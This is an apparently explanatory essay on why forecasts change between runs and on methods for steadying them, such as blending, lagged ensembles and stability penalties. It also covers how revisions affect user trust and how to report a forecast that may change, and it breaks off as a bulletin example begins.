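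Their own explanation is that 17 members are too few. Suppose that one member in 17 shows heavy rain, which gives a stated chance of 6%. The true chance could easily be 2% or 20%. If it was 20% all day and the members were independent, all three earlier runs would have had at least one member showing heavy rain 93% of the time. If it was 2%, this would have happened only 2% of the time. The earlier runs are thus extra samples that help to estimate the true chance. Small samples can't be the full explanation, though, because persistence still helped when Marchal and colleagues pooled the members of all four runs. Perhaps members of the same run share errors, so that a risk found by four separate runs is better supported than one found by the same number of members in a single run.

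The two results are compatible because the studies tested different things. Richardson and colleagues found that forecasts that moved less mostly didn't have smaller errors. Marchal and colleagues found that a stated probability should be adjusted using the probabilities from earlier runs for the same event. This adjustment would not improve a forecast whose latest probability already reflected everything in the earlier ones. It worked for the French ensemble because each run's probability is based only on that run's own members.

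The adjusted probabilities more closely matched how often heavy rain fell, but they were no better at separating days with heavy rain from days without. Marchal and colleagues tested one ensemble over a single year, and they expect persistence to matter less in a larger ensemble. A forecaster can reasonably take a small risk more seriously when successive forecasts keep showing it, but shouldn't assume that a storm track is right because it hasn't moved.

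### Steadier machine-learning forecasts

Machine-learning weather models may make this mistake more tempting. Since March 2026 the German weather service has officially used one, AICON, alongside ICON, its conventional model based on the equations of physics. *AICON* (2026) compares the two models' Flip-Flop Indices in April 2026 for wind speed, humidity, surface pressure and rain. AICON's index was lower for every variable and at every horizon, in the tropics and further north.

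The paper describes the index as adding up only the revisions that move a forecast away from the final value, which differs from the Australian definition. By that description, a forecast for Saturday that drifted from 24 to 18 degrees would count as 6 degrees of flip-flopping, instead of none, if the final value was 24. The comparison between the two models is still fair if the index was calculated the same way for both, but the values may not be comparable with those from other studies.

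A more serious problem is that AICON's maps are smoother than ICON's, with less variation over distances below about 250 km, and smoothing lowers the index. If the office moved each of its five forecasts halfway towards 21 degrees, its Flip-Flop Index would fall from 3.7 to 1.8 without any new information. Smoothing probably accounts for part of AICON's advantage, but the paper doesn't measure how much. Dividing by the variation within the maps, as Zsótér and colleagues do, would be a simple check.

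AICON's surface pressure forecasts flip-flopped less than ICON's in April, but in the year to February 2026 they were less accurate than ICON's beyond about two days ahead. *AICON* suggests that forecasters may trust a consistent model more, but for pressure, at least, consistency would be a poor reason to do so.

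## Making forecasts steadier and what that costs

Forecasts change partly in response to news and partly because of noise in how they are produced, such as noise from a small ensemble or from parameters estimated from a short record. Most methods for making forecasts steadier remove some of both. Removing noise usually makes forecasts more accurate too, but removing the response to news means users get the news late.

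### Averaging more runs

The safest method is to publish the average of a large ensemble. Two ensembles given identical data still differ by chance, but if the members' errors are independent, the typical difference between the averages shrinks with the square root of the number of members. With a spread of 3 degrees, the averages of two 17-member ensembles typically differ by about 1 degree, and those of two 50-member ensembles by about 0.6.

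Averaging can't remove an error that all members share, and it can hide information. If half the members forecast a storm and half forecast a calm day, the average is a breezy day that no member forecasts.

Neural networks produce similar noise because their training starts from random numbers. Van Belle and colleagues kept a running average of their network's parameters during training, which made separate training runs agree more closely. A forecaster can measure this noise by rerunning a model on the same data with different random numbers, because any difference between the forecasts can't come from new information.

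### Refitting less often

Refitting can also move a forecast when the news is small, as when a new shrinkage rate cut the weather office's Saturday forecast by almost three degrees. The office can avoid this by keeping its old parameters for a while, and it can still use new data in the meantime. *Incremental forecasting*, Nixtla's guide to its forecasting software, describes a function that adds the latest observations and recalculates the model's inputs without changing the fitted parameters.

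Zanotti tested ten "global" models, each trained on thousands of series at once, over about a year. Without any refitting, the error of their point forecasts rose by less than 5%. Old parameters affected their forecast ranges more, but with moderately long gaps between refits the ranges usually got worse by less than 2%. He suggests refitting every 21 to 30 days for daily data and up to every 8 weeks for weekly data.

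The result was different for exponential smoothing, a standard method that gives recent data more weight, which he fitted to each series separately. Fewer refits made its forecasts steadier but less accurate at every step. A likely reason is that one more week of data adds almost nothing to what a global model has already learned from thousands of series, so its parameters change mostly because of noise. A model of a single product has only that product's sales to learn from.

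Spiliotis and Petropoulos found that keeping a model's form and re-estimating only some of its parameters could match or beat the accuracy of full updating, with much less computing. But fewer updates don't always make forecasts steadier. According to Van Belle and colleagues, the same study found that LightGBM, which forecasts with decision trees, became slightly less steady when updated less often. A tree splits its data at fixed thresholds, so a small change in an input near a threshold can shift the forecast abruptly.

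The danger of refitting rarely is that the world may change between refits. Zanotti's conclusion assumes a fairly stable process behind the data. Katz (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, gives a rule for when to choose a new model form:

change the form if q × K × c > R

Changing the form of the forecast is worthwhile when qKc > R, where q is the probability that the present form is wrong enough to matter, K is the number of periods the error would last, c is the avoidable loss per period, and R is the cost of changing, including the disruption from new forecasts. With a 30% probability, 12 months and a loss of £100 a month, the expected loss is £360. If changing costs £500, the forecaster should keep the old form.

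Katz tested versions of this idea on 47,982 monthly series. The choice of form mattered so little on average that a fixed schedule that needed little computation did about as well as choosing again every month. A trigger based only on the current form's forecast errors did no better than a fixed schedule with the same number of searches. A trigger that fitted twelve candidate forms and compared their scores on held-out data beat such a schedule only slightly, by 0.4% at 18 months ahead in one version. How well the model fitted its past data didn't predict when its forecasts would get worse.

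### Pooling the last few runs

A weather office can enlarge its ensemble without running more simulations by adding the members of earlier runs for the same date, which forecasters call a lagged ensemble. For point forecasts, this amounts to averaging the last few forecasts. The made-up office forecast 24, 19, 23, 18 and 21 degrees for Saturday. If it had published the average of its last two runs from Tuesday on, the sequence would have been 24, 21.5, 21, 20.5 and 19.5. The Flip-Flop Index would have fallen from 3.7 to zero, and the plans of a pool that opens above 20 degrees would have reversed once instead of four times.

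Older runs are usually less accurate, so pooling them with the latest run can help or hurt. The office's errors have a standard deviation of 2.5 degrees on Thursday and 2 on Friday. If the two errors were independent, averaging the two forecasts would reduce the standard deviation to 1.6. But if the office's forecasts were sound, Thursday's error would be Friday's error plus Friday's revision. The average's error would then be Friday's error plus half the revision, which would raise the standard deviation to 2.14.

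Some real forecasts are closer to the first case. Godahewa and colleagues point out that the winning entry in the M5 competition, a contest to forecast Walmart's sales, in effect averaged forecasts from different origins. Its creators did this to improve accuracy and did not consider stability.

### Blending the new forecast with the old one

Godahewa and colleagues propose a simple procedure that works with any model, and even with human judgement. The forecaster publishes a weighted average of the new forecast and the one already published:

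published = w × last published + (1 − w) × new

Suppose a hospital has forecast 10 flu patients for a day next month, and the data now justify 20. If it gives equal weight to the new forecast and the last published one, it publishes 15. If the next two runs also give 20, it publishes 17.5 and then 18.75. This looks like a steady rise, and its Flip-Flop Index is zero. But a manager who opens an extra ward when the forecast reaches 18 opens it two rounds late, and in all three rounds the hospital has published a number it had reason to think was too low.

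Anyone who knows the rule can predict each step and recover the hidden forecast. With equal weights, a step from 10 to 15 is half of the real revision, so the real forecast is 20. Readers who don't know the rule are misinformed, because they take 15 to be the real forecast.

The same arithmetic is right if the jump to 20 was partly noise. Suppose that such jumps usually turn out to be half wrong, so that the next runs average 15:

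| Round | New forecast, real news | Published | New forecast, half noise | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 20 | 17.5 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 20 | 18.75 | 15 | 15 |

In the second case the blend goes straight to the best estimate and, on average, stays there.

A gentler version blends the new forecast with the previous raw forecast instead of the published one. In the first case it would publish 15 and then 20, so it is only one round late, but it also steadies forecasts less. At a weight of 1, it publishes each run one round late and leaves the jumps between runs unchanged.

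Godahewa and colleagues tried both versions on four datasets with up to five models. The table compares the first version with the unblended forecasts. The monthly series are 48,000 sets of business, economic and population data, forecast up to six months ahead with a neural network called N-BEATS. The sales are daily Walmart sales of 3,049 products, forecast up to 16 days ahead with a linear regression. Movement is the average size of the revisions.

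| Weight on old forecast | Error, monthly series | Movement, monthly series | Error, sales | Movement, sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.6% | −10% | −0.6% | −22% |
| 0.6 | +2.0% | −52% | −1.3% | −57% |
| 0.8 | +7.1% | −73% | −1.3% | −75% |
| 1 (never revise) | +18.0% | −100% | +1.8% | −100% |

Never revising reduced accuracy by 18% on the monthly series but by less than 2% on the sales. Newer data therefore improved the monthly forecasts a lot and the sales forecasts very little, so most of the movement in the sales forecasts was noise. Godahewa and colleagues suggest a related explanation, which is that blending flattens trends and seasonal patterns, and these are stronger in the monthly series. The small gains on the monthly series also depended on the model, since blending made the LightGBM forecasts for those series less accurate at every weight.

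### Penalising revisions during training

Blending corrects a finished forecast. Van Belle, Crevits and Verbeke proposed in 2023 to train the model to revise less in the first place. For each training example, the network forecasts from one origin and again from the origin before it, so most dates get two forecasts. Training then minimises

loss = forecast error + λ × difference between the two forecasts

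A larger λ gives steadier forecasts. At a very high λ, the network can learn to forecast zero every time, which is perfectly stable but useless. Van Belle and colleagues report in *Using dynamic loss weighting to boost improvements in forecast stability* (2024) that changing λ during training made forecasts steadier still without a loss of accuracy.

When Godahewa and colleagues tested the 2023 version on a smaller collection of monthly series, it cut movement by 26% and slightly improved accuracy. But on the 48,000 series, it cut movement by 18% and raised the error by 1.6%. Blending with a weight of 0.4 cut movement by 32% on the same 48,000 series with no loss of accuracy.

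In 2024 Van Belle and three co-authors extended the penalty to probability distributions that follow a normal curve. In 2026 Van Belle and colleagues extended it to distributions of any shape. They report how much steadiness a given loss of accuracy buys:

| Extra error | Reduction in movement, monthly series | Reduction in movement, Walmart sales |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 26% | 60% |
| 1% | 30% | 65% |
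| 5% | 57% | 86% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% |

The first 0.5% of extra error adds far more steadiness than any later 0.5%. On the monthly series, blending the same network's forecasts with equal weights cut movement by 43% and raised error by 3.9%, while the penalty cut movement by about as much and raised error by 2.5%. The two methods did about equally well on the sales data. Blending was better for near-total stability, because it keeps the first forecast, while a heavy penalty flattens all the forecasts.

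The penalty can also target part of the distribution. A retailer that sets its stock by the upper end of the range could penalise revisions in the tails more heavily. On the monthly series, this halved the movement in the tails but raised the error there by 3.9% and the overall error by 1%. Penalising revisions to whole distributions may also make ranges too similar across horizons, when they should be wider at longer ones.

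Replacing the model can make forecasts both steadier and more accurate. Exponential smoothing had 7% to 8% more error on the monthly series and 13% more movement than Van Belle and colleagues' unpenalized network.

*Accuracy-Preserving Stability Regularization for Large-Scale Retail Demand Forecasting* (2026) compares adding a stability penalty during training with smoothing finished forecasts. Smoothing raised the error by about 1.7% to 2.3%, while the penalty raised it by at most 0.7%. Smoothing removed more raw movement, but the penalised model was steadier after adjusting for scale.

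Ma and colleagues added a similar penalty to a simple statistical model of 414 hourly series. The variance of forecasts for the same hour fell by 16% for a typical series. The error rose by 3.9% one hour ahead but fell by up to about 6% at three or more hours ahead. The penalty may not have caused that improvement, because the new loss also included errors up to 24 hours ahead, while the comparison model minimised only its one-hour error. They acknowledge that the penalty treats a "justified" revision, such as more demand for winter clothes after a sudden cold spell, the same as a "gratuitous" one.

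### Withholding a change

Forecasters also smooth their forecasts by hand, for example when they hesitate to publish a change they might have to reverse. Ma and colleagues cite evidence that economic forecasters at the Federal Reserve may smooth theirs on purpose.

This habit works roughly like a threshold. Suppose the weather office publishes a new forecast only if it differs from the published one by more than 5 degrees. It would publish 24, 24, 24, 18 and 18. These forecasts never reverse, but on Friday the latest run gives 21 while the published forecast is still 18. If Saturday reaches 22, the published forecast is wrong by 4 degrees instead of the latest run's 1. The rule also combines small changes into one large one.

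An unwritten threshold is worse than a blend with a known weight because people outside the office can't work out what the forecaster really expects. Van Belle and colleagues cite research showing that small manual adjustments often make a model's forecasts worse, except when the adjustments account for extreme events.

### Finding out what smoothing removes

A forecaster can check past forecasts to see whether smoothing would remove noise or news. For each past revision, let r be the new forecast minus the old one, and e the final outcome minus the new forecast. If the forecaster had kept a weight w on the old forecast, the error would have been e + w × r. Its average square is

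average of e² + 2w × average of e × r + w² × average of r²

If revisions are uncorrelated with the errors that follow, the middle term is zero, and any smoothing makes the forecast worse. If revisions tend to go too far, outcomes tend to fall below the forecast after upward revisions, so the middle term is negative and some smoothing helps.

The best weight on the old forecast comes from fitting a line that predicts e from r. If the slope is −0.3, the outcome after a 10-point rise is on average 3 points below the new forecast, and the best weight is 0.3. If the slope is zero, so is the best weight. If the slope is positive, the forecaster is revising too little, as the economists in Nordhaus's tests were, and blending in the old forecast would make that worse.

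The formula also explains why light smoothing seems to barely reduce accuracy in the experiments. When the forecast is sound, smoothing increases the mean squared error by w² times the variance of the revisions, which is 4% of that variance at a weight of 0.2 and 64% at a weight of 0.8.

The published forecasts should also be checked, because past revisions should not predict later ones. If a forecaster blends a sound forecast with the last published value, giving that value weight w, the slope from one published revision to the next is w. In the hospital's sequence, for example, each step is half of the one before. A slope near zero after blending suggests that the forecaster has removed only noise.

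Average accuracy can hide the harm that smoothing does at turning points, because they are rare. Suppose smoothing cuts the average error from 100 to 97 in the 95% of weeks that are ordinary, but raises it from 150 to 190 in the weeks when demand changes direction. The overall average error still falls, from 102.5 to 101.7. A forecaster should compare the errors at turning points separately. But choosing those weeks in hindsight favours a model that always predicts a turn, so the forecaster should also count false alarms. A fairer test is to take every large revision and check whether the outcome was closer to the old forecast or the new one.

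Judging whether blending a new forecast with the previous one improves accuracy takes many revisions, because blending can help in one case and hurt in another. If IHME had averaged each of its US death projections with the previous one, its projection of 8 April 2020 would have been about 71,000 instead of 60,000, which is closer to the actual toll of 156,000. But its projection of 4 May would have been about 104,000 instead of 134,000, which is further from the actual toll.

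### Should the forecaster smooth for the user?

The best argument for smoothing a forecast's response to real news is that plans are costly to change. A factory that has ordered materials may prefer a slightly less accurate forecast that moves half as much. In Van Belle and colleagues' simulation, a seller earned more with the steadier of two equally accurate forecasters. They also describe inventory experiments by Pritularga and Kourentzes, in which it could help to make forecasts even steadier than those from the true process behind demand, provided that accuracy didn't fall much.

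One argument against smoothing is that users should weigh the cost of changing a plan when they decide whether to change it. If a forecaster expects 20 patients and says so, a hospital manager can still leave the staff rota as it is until the next forecast. If the forecaster reports a smoothed figure of 15, the manager will plan for a number the forecaster doesn't believe. Smoothing also delays the news for other users, who may be able to change their plans at no cost.

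Users can also smooth an honest forecast themselves, so if they weigh their costs properly, they can do at least as well with an honest forecast as with a smoothed one. The simulated seller did not weigh its costs fully, because its ordering rule counted the fee for each change but not the chance that the next forecast would reverse it. With the jumpy forecaster, that reversal was predictable, and a seller who had studied the forecaster's record could have allowed for it.

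This reply assumes that users have the time and skill to do so. But many companies feed forecasts straight into software that changes orders whenever the forecast changes. It is usually still better to have the software ignore small changes than to alter the forecast, since other people may be reading it. If only the ordering system uses the forecast, it makes little difference where the smoothing happens, as long as someone keeps the raw forecasts and checks how much the smoothing delays the response to turning points.

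## Reporting a forecast that may change

Forecasters often smooth their forecasts because they fear that people will stop trusting one that keeps changing. ECMWF's *Jumpiness*, a guide for users of the European weather centre's models, says that always following the latest run gives the smallest errors over a long period. It still advises forecasters to avoid sudden changes, because customers dislike them and may have taken precautions that are expensive to reverse. Experiments suggest that changing a forecast does reduce trust, but usually only slightly, and that forecasters can do a lot to limit the loss.

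### How much trust a change costs

Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, ran three experiments in which psychology students advised schools on whether to close for snow. The students were to recommend closing if they expected six inches or more. For each of 24 imaginary storms, they saw Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts for Wednesday, gave their advice and learned how much snow had fallen. They also rated their trust in the forecasts on a six-point scale. Sometimes Tuesday's forecast differed from Monday's by an inch or two, and sometimes the snowfall differed from Tuesday's forecast.

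| Experiment | Students | Trust lost when the forecast changed | Trust lost when the forecast was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 363 | 0.14 points (d = 0.24) | 0.42 points (d = 0.79) |
| Second | 162 | 0.20 points (d = 0.34) | 0.39 points (d = 0.69) |
| Third | 158 | 0.35 points (d = 0.61) | 0.45 points (d = 0.79) |

Cohen's d compares a difference with how much the ratings vary. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

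A forecaster with new data can change the forecast or leave it alone, so Burgeno and Joslyn compared changed forecasts that were right with unchanged forecasts that were wrong. Participants trusted the changed forecasts more in all three experiments (3.25 against 2.96, 3.29 against 3.10, and 3.21 against 3.11), although the last difference could be due to chance.

A newer forecast isn't always better. According to ECMWF's guide, pressure forecasts for northern Europe were less accurate than those made 12 or 24 hours earlier about 15% of the time at two days ahead and about 40% of the time at six days. But keeping an old forecast can also be a mistake. In October 2016, forecasters in Washington State warned of a historic windstorm and didn't immediately downgrade the warning when the risk began to fall. The extreme winds never came, and critics across the country called the forecast a gross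 exaggeration.

Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, repeated the task with 398 students and more realistic forecasts. They used 130 pairs of forecasts, most taken unaltered from records of a February 2017 snowstorm in the eastern US. This time, a change between the two forecasts slightly raised trust instead of lowering it. Each extra inch of difference between them lowered the odds of a worse trust rating by about 7%, while each inch of error raised those odds by 15%.

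They suggest several reasons for the conflict. Most of the real forecasts had changed upwards, and the actual snowfall was usually higher still, so the changes seemed to improve the forecasts. Some changes were also much larger than before, and students may have taken them as an honest sign of uncertainty.

They also suggest that changes reduce trust more when they cross the six-inch line, which fits all four experiments. In the 2023 experiment, 31% of the changes crossed it, and trust rose slightly. In the first two experiments of 2020, half of the changes crossed it, and trust fell by 0.14 and 0.20 points. In the third, every change crossed it, and trust fell by 0.35 points. The experiments differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive, but the pattern would make sense if people mostly mind changes that force them to change their plans. If so, reversals would reduce trust, while other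 revisions would reduce it little or not at all.

The students also responded to the change itself. In 2023, the range of snowfall that wouldn't surprise them grew by about 0.6 inches for each inch of difference between the forecasts. In the second experiment of 2020, 23% advised closing when a forecast had changed to four inches, compared with 9% when it had been four inches all along. This caution is understandable, but the size of a forecast's latest change is a poor guide to its error.

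A stated probability is a better guide. Half of the students in 2023 also saw the chance of six inches or more, which lowered the odds of a worse trust rating by about 20%. They also gave slightly better advice, recommending that schools close more often when closing was the cheaper choice on average and less often when it wasn't. Burgeno and Joslyn had adjusted these probabilities to match how often heavy snow fell. In their 2020 study, six inches fell half of the time whatever the stated chance was, and showing the probabilities made no difference.

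### Readers who expect the change to continue

If a forecast is sound, the best guess of the next forecast is the current one, but most people guess differently. In *Forecasting forecasts*, Hohle and Teigen (2015) told 62 students in Oslo about a climate scientist who forecasts the rise in sea level by 2100. Half read that her forecast had risen from 20 cm in 2000 to 40 cm in 2013, and half that it had fallen from 60 cm to 40 cm. The students then guessed what she would forecast in another ten years. The first group guessed 50 cm on average, and the second guessed 37 cm.

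In one study, 243 Americans considered a forecast of the chance of roughly three degrees of warming, which had either risen from 60% to 70% or fallen from 80% to 70%. Depending on the version, between 63% and 83% expected the next forecast to move further in the same direction, and only about 10% expected it to stay at 70%. The results were similar when the forecasts came from a computer model, which suggests that people were not allowing for experts who change their minds too slowly. Hohle and Teigen (2019), in *When probabilities change*, found that people still expected the trend to continue when they thought about the forecast more deliberately.

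In the first snow experiment, by contrast, only 10% of the students' estimates were above Tuesday's forecast when it had risen from Monday's, and 12% were below it when it had fallen. In the third, the figures were 4% and 8%. The students relied almost entirely on the latest forecast. An extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised their estimates by about 0.8 inches, and an extra inch in Monday's raised them by about 0.1.

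Two differences between the tasks could explain this. Hohle and Teigen asked about the forecaster's next forecast, ten years away, while Burgeno and Joslyn asked about tomorrow's snow. The students in the snow experiments also found out after every storm how accurate the forecast had been. Extrapolation is therefore probably a bigger problem for slowly updated forecasts of distant outcomes, such as warming or government debt, than for tomorrow's weather.

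### Changed advice and forewarning

Changing advice about what to do may damage credibility more than changing a number. In *When guidance changes*, Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey showed 1,900 Americans the official projection of COVID-19 deaths in early April 2020. Those who first read how President Trump had earlier played down the virus found the government less credible and changed their own estimates less in response to the projection. However, they may have been reacting to the earlier statements being wrong rather than to the change.

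Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021) used more neutral material in *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*. They gave 300 people in Canada and the US short passages about masks, distancing and how the virus spreads. One version stressed that the guidance or the science had changed, and the other that it had stayed the same. People who read about changes rated the expertise of public health authorities 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale, and that of scientists 0.44 points lower. Canadians who read about changes were also less willing to download a contact-tracing app, but Americans were not.

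In a second study with 1,399 Americans, some people first read a short explanation that guidance changes because the evidence keeps improving. It asked them to imagine being a public health official in that position. Stressing the changes lowered people's opinion of the authorities and their willingness to protect themselves, but only among those who had not read the explanation.

In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran five survey experiments in the US on projections. Vivid accounts of the most alarming projections, which left out the uncertainty, raised support for using models to guide policy by 21%. But they found that if reports play down the uncertainty and the projection later reverses, the reversal can cancel this gain or even lower trust in science.

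Stating a range does little to reduce people's trust in a number. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, one of them on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. The experiments were about present facts, such as migration figures, so the result may not carry over fully to forecasts.

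The average may also hide differences between readers. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that stating uncertainty lowers trust among people whose beliefs already fit the evidence. If so, hedging a forecast would lower trust somewhat among readers who already agree with it. This may help explain why experiments on different topics have had conflicting results.

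### Past forecasts on one chart

Suppose a finance ministry publishes a forecast every Friday of how fast the economy grew in the last quarter of the year. On 2 January the forecast is −0.2% at an annual rate, down from +0.3% a week earlier. The official figure comes out on 6 February.

The simplest way to put this change in context is to chart every forecast the ministry has made for that quarter. Readers can then see whether the forecast has been drifting in one direction or going back and forth, and whether half a point is a large move. The New York Fed shows the history of its nowcast this way.

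Earlier forecasts can also help readers judge the latest one. ECMWF's guide includes a record of rain forecasts for Volkel in the Netherlands, made about 3.5, 4 and 4.5 days ahead. When all three forecasts predicted more than 2 mm of rain, it fell 74% of the time. When only the latest did, it fell 36% of the time, and when only the earliest did, it fell 15% of the time.

The main danger is that readers may extend the line. The ministry could reduce this risk by drawing a band after the last point, centred on today's forecast, to show where next week's forecast is likely to be.

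A chart also misleads if its points aren't comparable. Every point should be a forecast for the same quarter, and a break in the line should mark any change of model. The ministry should plot the forecasts as it published them. If it recalculates old forecasts with today's model or corrected data, they will look steadier and more accurate than they were.

### Intervals from past errors

The ministry can build an interval from its own record by collecting the errors of all its forecasts made five weeks before an official figure. If those errors have a standard deviation of 1 point and roughly follow a normal curve, the 95% interval is −2.2% to 1.8%. This usually reflects the uncertainty better than an interval calculated from how well the model fits its data. Intervals of that second kind were far too narrow for the French epidemic curves of March 2020.

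The errors must come from forecasts at the same horizon that used only the data available at the time. *Pancasting* (Brooks, 2020) shows that testing a US flu forecasting model on the final, corrected data makes it look better than it would have been in practice.

A short record also makes a 95% interval hard to check. With 40 past quarters, the interval depends almost entirely on the one or two largest misses. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, point out that a 95% interval for US presidential elections should fail about once in 80 years. Ten elections are too few to confirm that rate. Even if ten independent events each had a 70% chance, anything from five to nine successes would be consistent with good calibration. A forecaster with a short record could publish a 50% or 80% interval instead, which is easier to check.

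Past errors also don't reflect kinds of events that haven't happened yet. Gelman and colleagues note that the 2020 election forecasts did not allow for a candidate dying or for many votes being lost or rejected. Listing such exclusions in a sentence is more useful than widening the interval without explanation.

### Why the interval doesn't show next week's movement

The interval of −2.2% to 1.8% is a range for the official figure, not for next Friday's forecast. How far the forecast moves next week depends on how much the ministry learns by then.

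If a forecast is sound, the variance of today's error equals the variance of the next revision plus the variance of the error that remains after it. The standard deviation of the next revision is therefore

√(σ_now² − σ_next²)

where σ_now is the standard deviation of today's error and σ_next is that of next week's. For example, if the error shrinks from 1 point to 0.95 in a week, the revision has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9025) = 0.31 points. The table shows how this changes with the amount of news, assuming that errors follow a normal curve:

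| News before the next forecast | Error after it | Typical revision | 95% range for the next forecast | Chance that it shows growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.99 | 0.14 | −0.5% to 0.1% | 8% |
| Employment figures | 0.95 | 0.31 | −0.8% to 0.4% | 26% |
| Several major releases | 0.80 | 0.60 | −1.4% to 1.0% | 37% |
| The official figure | 0 | 1.00 | −2.2% to 1.8% | 42% |

The interval for the official figure is the same in every row. A reader who mistakes it for the range of next week's forecast will think a 1.5-point revision is normal, when in a quiet week a revision that large would be a sign that something is wrong. IHME made a similar mistake in 2020 when it defended its changing death projections by saying that they stayed within the uncertainty bounds.

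Treating a steady forecast as accurate is the opposite mistake. In the first row, the forecast will hardly move because the ministry will learn almost nothing, but the forecast could still be wrong by two points.

The chance of a reversal also grows with the number of updates. If the error shrinks by 0.05 points a week, there is roughly an even chance that at least one of the next four forecasts will show growth, compared with 26% for the next one alone. A newspaper that reports "economy shrinking" on 2 January therefore has a fair chance of having to report the reverse within a month.

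The formula only works for a sound forecast. If the ministry's past revisions at this horizon have had a standard deviation of 0.5 points instead of 0.31, it should publish the 0.5, since that is how much readers will see the forecast move. It should then look for the cause. Richardson and colleagues measured past revisions of storm-track forecasts directly. A single figure like this lets readers use their own thresholds. For example, a firm that will freeze hiring if the forecast drops below −0.5% can calculate that there is a 17% chance of this happening next Friday.

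Today's interval also has to allow for all later revisions. Gelman and colleagues criticise *The Economist*'s 2020 election model, which two of them had worked on, because it used current economic conditions without allowing for how these might change by November. They expect that allowing for such changes would have lowered the chance of winning that the model gave Biden in the early months.

### Explaining what changed

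The ministry can also list how much each new figure moved the forecast, as nowcasters do in a news decomposition. Suppose the forecast fell from 0.3% to −0.2%. The list might show that shop sales lowered it by 0.4 points, because they fell in November when the model had expected a small rise, and that a correction to October's exports lowered it by the other 0.1.

Readers can easily mistake this list for an explanation of the economy. The fall in shop sales lowered the forecast because it was unexpected, but it may be a symptom of the economy's weakness rather than its cause. The list also depends on the model. In 2025, for example, the nowcasts reacted to imports in opposite ways.

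Changing the data and the model in the same week makes the list ambiguous. Suppose that the ministry had also replaced its model that week, and that it ran both models on both weeks' data:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Last week's data | +0.3% | +0.2% |
| This week's data | 0.0% | −0.2% |

If the ministry updates the data first, the new data lower the forecast by 0.3 points and the new model lowers it by 0.2. If it changes the model first, the new model lowers the forecast by 0.1 points and the new data lower it by 0.4. Both breakdowns are correct, so a ministry that wants to play down its new model can report only the second. Publishing all four numbers prevents this.

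Running two versions of the model, as the Atlanta Fed did with gold imports in 2025, also lets readers follow the difference over time. But readers may pick the version they prefer, or assume the truth must lie between the two. Both versions of GDPNow were well below the official figure. The forecaster should therefore say which version is the main one and why.

A forecaster that replaces its model needs to tell readers clearly. The New York Fed (2023) did so when it resumed its weekly nowcast, which it had suspended in September 2021 because of pandemic uncertainty. It explained that the new model lets the volatility of the economy change over time and can detect outliers, and it published an analysis of how the model performed during the pandemic.

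Such a test is useful but favors the new model, because the economists designed its new features after seeing the pandemic data. It is weaker evidence about how the model would handle a different kind of shock. A notice of a model change can also lead readers to dismiss a real change in the outlook as technical, so it should include what the old model would forecast today.

### Outcomes by assumption

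When a forecast depends on an uncertain decision, a table with one row per assumption is clearer than a single number. IHME's COVID-19 forecasting team, in *Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States*, projected cumulative US deaths up to 28 February 2021 under several assumptions about distancing and masks:

| Assumption | Projected deaths |
|---|---|
| States reimpose distancing when daily deaths pass 8 per million people | 511,000 |
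| The same, and 85% of people wear masks in public | 416,000 |
| The same, and 95% of people wear masks in public | 382,000 |

If mask-wearing then rose or fell, readers could move to another row without thinking IHME had changed its mind. The first and last rows differ by about 130,000 deaths, which shows how much the forecast depends on the assumption about mask-wearing.

The interval for the first row was 470,000 to 578,000, which doesn't reach the figures in the second row. Each row's interval covers only the uncertainty that remains if that row's assumption holds, so a reader who quotes it as the range of possible outcomes leaves out the largest source of doubt, which is whether the assumption will hold.

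Readers may also assume that the rows are equally likely, or that the middle one is the real forecast. The forecaster can add a probability for each row. If that is impossible, it helps to separate the reader's choices from conditions nobody controls. *Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025* (2025) combines two speeds at which the virus might escape immunity, 20% or 50% a year, with three vaccine policies: no recommendation, a recommendation for people at high risk, and one for everyone eligible. Officials choose the policy, so they can compare all three at each speed, and only the two speeds need probabilities.

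A good match with one row doesn't prove that its assumption held. The recorded US death toll at the end of February 2021 was about 513,000, very close to IHME's first row. But most states had not reimposed full distancing when their deaths passed the threshold, so errors elsewhere in the projection must have cancelled out.

### Saying in advance what would reverse the forecast

A report on a forecast is more useful if it names the next important data release and the result that would change the forecast's direction. The statement "forecasts are subject to revision" is true of every forecast, so it gives readers no information about a particular one.

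The ministry can work this out from the weights in its model. Suppose the employment figures are due on 9 January, the model predicts 100,000 new jobs, and each extra 1,000 jobs raises the growth forecast by 0.004 points. The forecast needs to rise by 0.2 points to reach zero, which takes 50,000 more jobs than predicted. So if employers added more than 150,000 jobs, the forecast will show growth again. The chance of this is 26%, as shown in the table above.

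Gretton and colleagues' result suggests that such warnings protect trust, although their study tested a general explanation, not a specific threshold. A threshold makes it harder for a forecaster to invent a reason for changing the forecast after the fact. Readers can check on the day whether the forecast changed as promised.

The statement can mislead readers into thinking that the ministry expects 150,000 or that nothing else could reverse the forecast. Another release on the same day might cancel the effect of the job figures. The ministry should give the chance that the job figures will reach the threshold, and say that the threshold holds if other data arrive as expected.

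Writing the statement can also show a ministry that it expects its forecast to rise next week, in which case it should raise the forecast now. The data behind the forecast, by contrast, can move in a direction that forecasters expect. Gelman and colleagues give the example of July 1988, when a well-informed political scientist could already expect the polls to move towards George H. W. Bush. A website that shows a forecast beside an average of the polls should explain that only the forecast allows for such shifts.

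### A bulletin for a forecast that has reversed

Here is a poor way to announce the ministry's new forecast:

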